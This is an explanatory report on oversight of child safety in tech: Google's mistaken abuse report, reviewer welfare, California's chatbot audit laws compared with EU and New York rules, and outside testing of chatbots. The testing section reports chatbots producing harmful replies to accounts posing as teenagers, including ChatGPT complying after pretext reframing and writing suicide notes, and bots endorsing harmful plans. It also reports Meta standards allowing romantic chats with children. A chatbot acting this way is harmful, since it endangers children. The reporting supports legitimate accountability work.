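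Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and that a further search of the account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought the video probably showed a private family moment.

Google's reviewer was judging what the picture showed, but the facts that made it innocent were outside it: the nurse's request, the consultation and the prescription. More training in recognising abuse would not have given the reviewer those facts. In Allegheny County, hotline staff could correct a faulty score partly because they had information that the software lacked, whereas Google's reviewer had almost the same information as the classifier.

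The appeal should have fixed this, since Google had Mark's explanation and later the police's conclusion, but it apparently had no duty to give weight to either. Mark could not take his case to anyone independent, and the police had no procedure for telling Google that it had been wrong. He considered suing but decided it would cost too much. Even the EU's rule on complaints to online platforms might not have helped him, because the files were private backups.

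Hill also found a father in Houston with an almost identical story, but nobody has published how often this happens. A company could estimate the rate by comparing its reports with the outcomes of police investigations, if police routinely sent it those outcomes.

A mistaken confirmation also gives a report more force than no confirmation, because once an employee has viewed a file, police anywhere in the country can generally open it without a warrant.

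### What the work does to reviewers

People who review this material can suffer lasting harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that reviewing disturbing content had damaged their mental health. Spence and colleagues surveyed content moderators in a 2024 study and found more psychological distress among those who saw disturbing material more often. The material probably caused the distress, though a survey can't prove it.

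The surest way to protect reviewers is to avoid showing them the same material again. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Once an analyst has labelled a file, NCMEC's software recognises later copies, so staff can concentrate on new files. The Stanford Internet Observatory found that, for the same reason, some companies report matching files without opening them.

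Changing how images look may also help reviewers. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested this in a working content-review team in 2019. Showing images in greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, while fully blurring them made the work difficult. The experiment measured mood, not trauma after years in the job. There is even less evidence on counselling, shorter shifts and rotation to other work, although employers commonly offer them.

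### More automation or compulsory confirmation?

Companies sent NCMEC 55.7 million images and videos in 2025. If people had to open every file to confirm it, at ten seconds each, the work would take roughly 155,000 hours, or 77 people working full time for a year. Ten seconds is far too short for most videos. Large technology companies could easily afford that many reviewers, but each person would have to open about 720,000 files, most of them copies of something that another person had already seen and classified.

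The case for automation is good for exact copies, because a human check adds little accuracy and harms the reviewer. A company could open only a random sample of files to check that its list and software were working. Opening every file would still have a legal advantage in the states covered by the Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits, but a faster procedure for obtaining warrants would achieve much the same thing without exposing more reviewers. The Stanford Internet Observatory wants the Supreme Court to settle whether police need a warrant to open a matched file that the company has not opened.

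When a file is flagged by a classifier or as a near-copy of known material, no person has yet judged that file, and a mistake can expose a family's private life or lead to a police investigation. A reviewer should therefore confirm the file before the company identifies the user to the police, and should see enough of the surrounding material to notice context such as a message to a doctor. Viewing that material intrudes further on the user's privacy, but a mistaken police investigation does more harm.

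A law requiring human confirmation could backfire in the United States. NCMEC avoids telling companies what to look for, because a court might then treat the companies as agents of the government and their warrantless searches as unlawful. If Congress required companies to open every file, a defendant could make the same argument about the employee's review. The police might then lose the permission to open the file without a warrant, which the review was supposed to give them.

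Congress could more safely require companies to state in each report whether anyone opened the file, and whether the software found an exact copy, a near-copy or something new. This would not force anyone to search anything, and it would let NCMEC and the police treat a file that a classifier flagged and nobody opened with more caution than an exact copy of a known image. It would not have restored Mark's account, which would have required an appeal to someone with the authority to overrule Google.

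## Audits and outside testing of products that children use

Google's reviewer could judge whether Mark's photographs showed abuse, but could not tell how many other parents the company had wrongly reported. Finding that out requires an audit, in which auditors can compare many decisions, read conversations that the software never flagged, and check whether anyone fixed the faults that reviewers kept finding.

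An audit can check a company's procedures or measure harm, and the results may not agree. For example, a 14-year-old may tell a chatbot that they are not eating. An auditor checking procedures asks whether the company has a crisis protocol, who is responsible for it and whether staff follow it. An auditor measuring harm repeats that conversation many times from test accounts and counts the dangerous replies. A company with an excellent protocol may still offer a chatbot that recommends starvation diets, and a chatbot may do well in this month's tests even though the company has no plan to retest it after the next update.

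Auditors need many tests to detect rare harms. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations produces a dangerous reply. An auditor who runs 300 conversations has only a 26% chance of seeing any dangerous replies, and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. The auditor could truthfully report finding none in 300 conversations, even though real users would receive about 1,000 in every million.

### The child safety audit in California

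Governor Newsom's office says SB 1119 contains the nation's first requirements for independent child safety audits, according to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026). The requirements apply to operators that let children use a companion chatbot.

1. The operator must have a first audit done by 1 January 2029 or before it first releases the chatbot, whichever is later.
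2. The auditor gets access to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for the job. The operator may restrict copying and note-taking, or insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises.
3. The auditor writes a report on whether the operator has set up, and kept to, policies and practices that comply with the law.
4. Within 30 business days of receiving the report, the operator sends a summary to the Attorney General. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury.
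5. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator posts a "high-level summary" on its website.
6. The operator repeats the audit every two years. It needs an earlier one before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

The report must cover the operator's policies for each requirement, its internal controls, any material departures from the law, and the senior staff responsible. It must also describe the measures taken against risks to children and include documentation of tests of whether those measures work. This documentation is the only part of the audit that clearly deals with measured harm. The operator can supply the tests itself, and the law doesn't require the auditor to converse with the chatbot.

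The law also doesn't specifically give the auditor access to the model, to users' conversations or to the staff who review them. An auditor could argue that a sample of conversations is necessary documentation, but an operator could answer that children's private messages are not documentation at all. The law provides no quick way to settle the dispute.

The sixth step may discourage thorough testing, because an operator that discovers a new risk in an update may have to pay for an early audit, but one that tests lightly may find nothing and release the update at once. Two years is also a long time for a product whose underlying model may change several times a year.

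Few people will read the full report. The Attorney General can request it only "for cause", the operator may then redact trade secrets and private information, and the report is confidential once the Attorney General has it. Parents will see only the high-level summary, which the operator publishes and presumably writes. The operator must keep the unredacted report for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward, so a prosecutor or an injured child's lawyer might obtain it later.

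Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from the audit until 2032. This probably exempts most specialised companion apps. Their other duties to children still apply, but until then no independent auditor has to check that they comply. Operators that bar children are also exempt, whatever their size, so no auditor has to test whether their age checks work.

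An earlier draft would have made more information public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2026, it would have required annual audits of operators under rules written by the Attorney General, who would have received the reports and published findings each year. Qualified researchers could have studied anonymised audit data. Industry groups objected that compliance would be burdensome, and one warned of disproportionate costs for start-ups. The revenue exemption partly addresses these objections, but it does not explain why researchers would no longer get access to data from the largest companies.

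The final law keeps some other ways of learning about problems. From July 2027, operators must let third parties report incidents to them, and by 2028 the Attorney General must set up a channel for consumer complaints. Starting by 2028, operators must also test every two years whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

### Two versions of one section

SB 1119 contains two versions of section 21814, which sets out the audit. One applies if another bill, AB 1405, became law and takes effect by 1 January 2027, and the other applies if not. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). AB 1405 sets no later effective date for the bill as a whole, so it takes effect on 1 January 2027 under California's ordinary rule. The version written for that case therefore applies.

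It is the shorter of the two and leaves out the rules that the auditor must be external to the operator, have no financial interest in it, and accept no payment that depends on the result. It also leaves out the requirement that the lead auditor sign under penalty of perjury, although the official digest at the top of SB 1119 still mentions that signature.

AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must be registered. The definition of these audits closely fits the ones in SB 1119. Registered auditors must be independent of the company and may not audit their own earlier work. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter being audited. Individual auditors may not seek a job with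 the company during the audit, but they can take one immediately afterwards. A 2025 version would have made them wait a year.

The reports must also include their limits, such as any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This could be the most useful rule for children's products. If an operator refuses to show an auditor any conversations, that refusal should appear in the report, though it might not appear in the public summary.

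But AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered auditors, and auditors do not have to register until 1 January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first child safety audits. An operator that finishes its audit in December 2028 could therefore use an unregistered auditor. SB 1119 would still require "an independent third-party auditor", but the version in force does not define independence. The operator might then hire the consultants who helped write its child safety policy, and a court would have to decide whether that was allowed.

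Registration also does not test auditors' skill. Auditors must list their qualifications and procedures, and the agency must state that it does not endorse them. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the registry. Accountants can satisfy several of the rules by following their profession's standards, which are strong on independence but were not written for judging a chatbot's responses to a distressed child.

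### A voluntary designation

SB 813, which Newsom signed the same day, focuses more on measuring risk. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing suitable ways to measure them. They may charge market rates, but their fees may not depend on the result.

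Sen. Jerry McNerney's AI auditing law does not require any company to hire an auditor, and his office calls it a voluntary framework. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive, which gives companies some reason to pay for one. A chatbot operator could also use a firm that does these audits for its SB 1119 audit and get a better examination than SB 1119 requires.

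Neither law defines a good audit of a children's chatbot. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish assessment standards, but the final law has no commission. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and called the two laws a small step towards creating one.

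The industry cited the same shortage to argue against compulsory audits. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the Business Software Alliance says AI auditing lacks comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources, and recommends impact assessments instead. The registry now addresses the concern about conduct. The objection about standards still holds, but companies' own impact assessments also lack comprehensive standards, and there is nobody outside the company to notice.

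### Self-assessment and outside audits in the EU

The EU mostly lets providers of high-risk education software assess their own products. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of an essay-marking tool follows a procedure called internal control, which doesn't require an outside body to examine the tool. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches a CE mark. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and authorities can demand the documents.

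Self-assessment is faster and cheaper than outside assessment, particularly while harmonised standards are missing and outside assessors would have little to assess against. But a company that assesses its own tool for marking students' work must decide whether the tool's errors are acceptable, and it loses sales if it decides they are not. The tool's CE mark will look much like the mark on a product that an independent laboratory has tested, and few parents will know the difference.

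Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether they comply with the Act, including its duties to protect minors and assess risks to children's rights. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the company must say within a month how it will act on the recommendations, or justify not acting. It must also publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed, whereas California requires operators to disclose far less.

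| | Who checks | What they check | How often | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Outside auditor | Policies and controls for child users | Every two years | High-level summary |
| EU AI Act, education software | The provider | The Act's requirements | Before sale and after substantial modification | Declaration and CE mark |
| Digital Services Act | Outside auditor | The platform's duties under the Act | Every year | Redacted report |
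| New York City hiring law | Outside auditor | Selection rates by sex and race | Every year | Summary of results |

Large platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. The overall opinions are hard to use because failing a single audited duty makes them negative. A platform with a defective advertising archive can therefore get the same verdict as one that exposes children to strangers, so readers have to go through the separate findings. Research based on these reports can compare auditors' methods and conclusions, but it can't establish whether fewer children came to harm. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) argues more generally that laws in both America and Europe often don't clearly define what "auditing" an AI system means.

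The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok and Meta over the protection of minors in the first half of 2024, before the audit reports came out. Audits of this kind seem better suited to giving a regulator leads than to replacing its investigations.

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are fairly well suited to a social network that teenagers use, but less so to chatbots, because private conversations fall outside the Act's definition of an online platform. A chatbot's web search might qualify as a very large search engine, but an audit would still not test how the chatbot responds to a child in crisis.

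### What happened in New York City

The best evidence on compulsory AI audits comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to post the results.

These audits measure an outcome, the rate at which a tool selects people from each group. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers often treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law doesn't forbid a low ratio or require the employer to do anything about it.

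Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and an employer could largely decide for itself whether its tool was covered. Two companies could use the same software but only one need an audit, because they gave its score different weight. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

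Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation was about $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the available evidence whether the law has reduced discrimination.

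The number of published audits later grew, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, though they were hard to find and interpret. Part of the difficulty, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), was that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In some circumstances, an audit could use data from other employers' applicants. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to judge its safety for 13-year-olds from conversations with adults.

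Enforcement was weak too. The state comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group (AI Audits USA, *Local Law 144 statistics*). The comptroller judged the department's enforcement and complaint handling inadequate, and found that it had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing (summary reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department has since promised to look for violations more actively, and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warns companies that they face more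 risk.

Some of these problems would be smaller for children's chatbots. Outsiders can't see how an employer uses a score, but anyone can open a companion app and check whether it remembers a user and offers friendship. Under SB 1119, the Attorney General also receives a summary, whereas New York does not collect reports centrally. SB 1119's penalties apply per affected child, so they could be far larger if a court accepts that a missing audit "affects" every child who uses the product.

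Null compliance could still occur. If a parent finds no audit summary on a companion app's website in 2030, the operator may have ignored the law, or it may consider itself exempt because it earned less than $500 million or because its chatbot can't meet social needs. Private companies don't usually publish their revenue, so the parent may be unable to check whether the operator falls below the threshold. A public list of operators that claim an exemption, with their reasons, would remove much of this uncertainty at very little cost.

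New York's audits produce a number that anyone can compare, but it is a narrow measure, and auditors have said that the audits are not complete evaluations. California's reports will be broader but may contain no comparable number. Child safety audits would be more useful if they included a few standard measurements, such as the share of dangerous replies in a fixed set of conversations that companies don't see beforehand.

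### Researchers who pose as teenagers

Outside groups have already produced numbers of this kind without any right of access. They open accounts as invented teenagers and record the replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend* in August 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders, alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT refused some requests, but often answered them after a researcher said the information was for a presentation or a friend. It also wrote suicide notes from an invented girl to her family. The group then repeated 60 prompts to collect 1,200 responses, and classed 53% as harmful.

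The group chose prompts that ought to trigger a refusal or a careful answer, and classified the responses itself, so the figure doesn't mean that half of ChatGPT's replies to teenagers were harmful. The test is better evidence of what a determined child could obtain than of what most children receive.

ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two advocacy groups, tested Character.AI in 2025 using accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, they counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media worked with a Stanford laboratory to test Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It rated the risk of AI companions like these as unacceptable for anyone under 18.

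Academic tests have used smaller samples but clearer criteria. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as three troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion bots. He proposed six bad ideas to each bot, and the bots endorsed them in 19 of 60 cases (32%). None supported a wish to try cocaine, but nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. Bots that refuse well-known dangers may still agree to a harmful plan that sounds gentle, and an auditor who tested only drugs, weapons and suicide would miss this.

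In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested how 25 chatbots responded to teenagers' emergencies, including suicidal thoughts and sexual assault. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, and companion bots did so in 22%. This gap is a strong argument against exempting small companion apps from audits.

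| Test | Product | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | ChatGPT | Harmful responses to risky prompts | 53% of 1,200 |
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative | Character.AI | Harmful interactions | 669 in 50 hours |
| Clark | Ten therapy and companion bots | Bad ideas endorsed | 19 of 60 |
| Brewster and colleagues | 25 chatbots | Appropriate responses to emergencies | 83% for general assistants, 22% for companions |

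These results can't be used to rank the products, because one test counts responses and another counts incidents per session. Adults wrote all the messages and may have been more direct or less persistent than a real 13-year-old. Companies have since replaced many of the models. The tests do show that children's accounts could get dangerous replies from products on the market, which a review of the companies' policies might never have revealed.

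Several companies changed their products after the tests. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after *Fake Friend*, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. It is hard to attribute these changes to the tests alone, because Adam Raine's parents had sued OpenAI in August 2025, Character.AI was also facing lawsuits, and both companies were under political pressure.

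To find out whether an announced change made a product safer, testers have to repeat the same conversations after the change, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT in 2026. It found that ChatGPT named a crisis hotline less often after the launch of new teen features, a result that an audit every two years could miss.

Outside testers can see a bad reply, but unlike an auditor with full access, they can't see whether a reviewer later read it or how often real children have similar conversations. An auditor could trace each of the testers' conversations through the company's logs. Neither SB 1119 nor AB 1405 requires this, but nothing in them prevents an operator from agreeing to it.

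### The rules that Meta approved

In August 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out the behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. One rule allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed it to describe a child as attractive, though the document prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

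According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

Case review would not have caught this, because a contractor who checked a flirtatious reply to a 13-year-old against the standards would have had to mark it acceptable. More training in the standards would have made the problem worse, and reviewers could have scored perfectly on consistency while approving the same harmful reply thousands of times.

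Some audits would also have missed the harmful rule in Meta's standards. An auditor who checked only whether Meta had written standards, senior approval and trained staff could have found all three. An auditor with a test account might have noticed the problem within an hour, and so might one who compared the standards with an outside rule, such as SB 1119's on simulated romance. A harmful internal rule on a subject the law doesn't list would be easier to overlook.

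Meta said later that month that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers, and to avoid potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

The public learned of the rules only because Reuters obtained the document. A California auditor who found something similar would put it in a confidential report, and parents would learn of it only if the operator's summary mentioned it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees if they report that the auditor is breaking its rules, but it doesn't protect an employee who tells the public what the audited company has approved.
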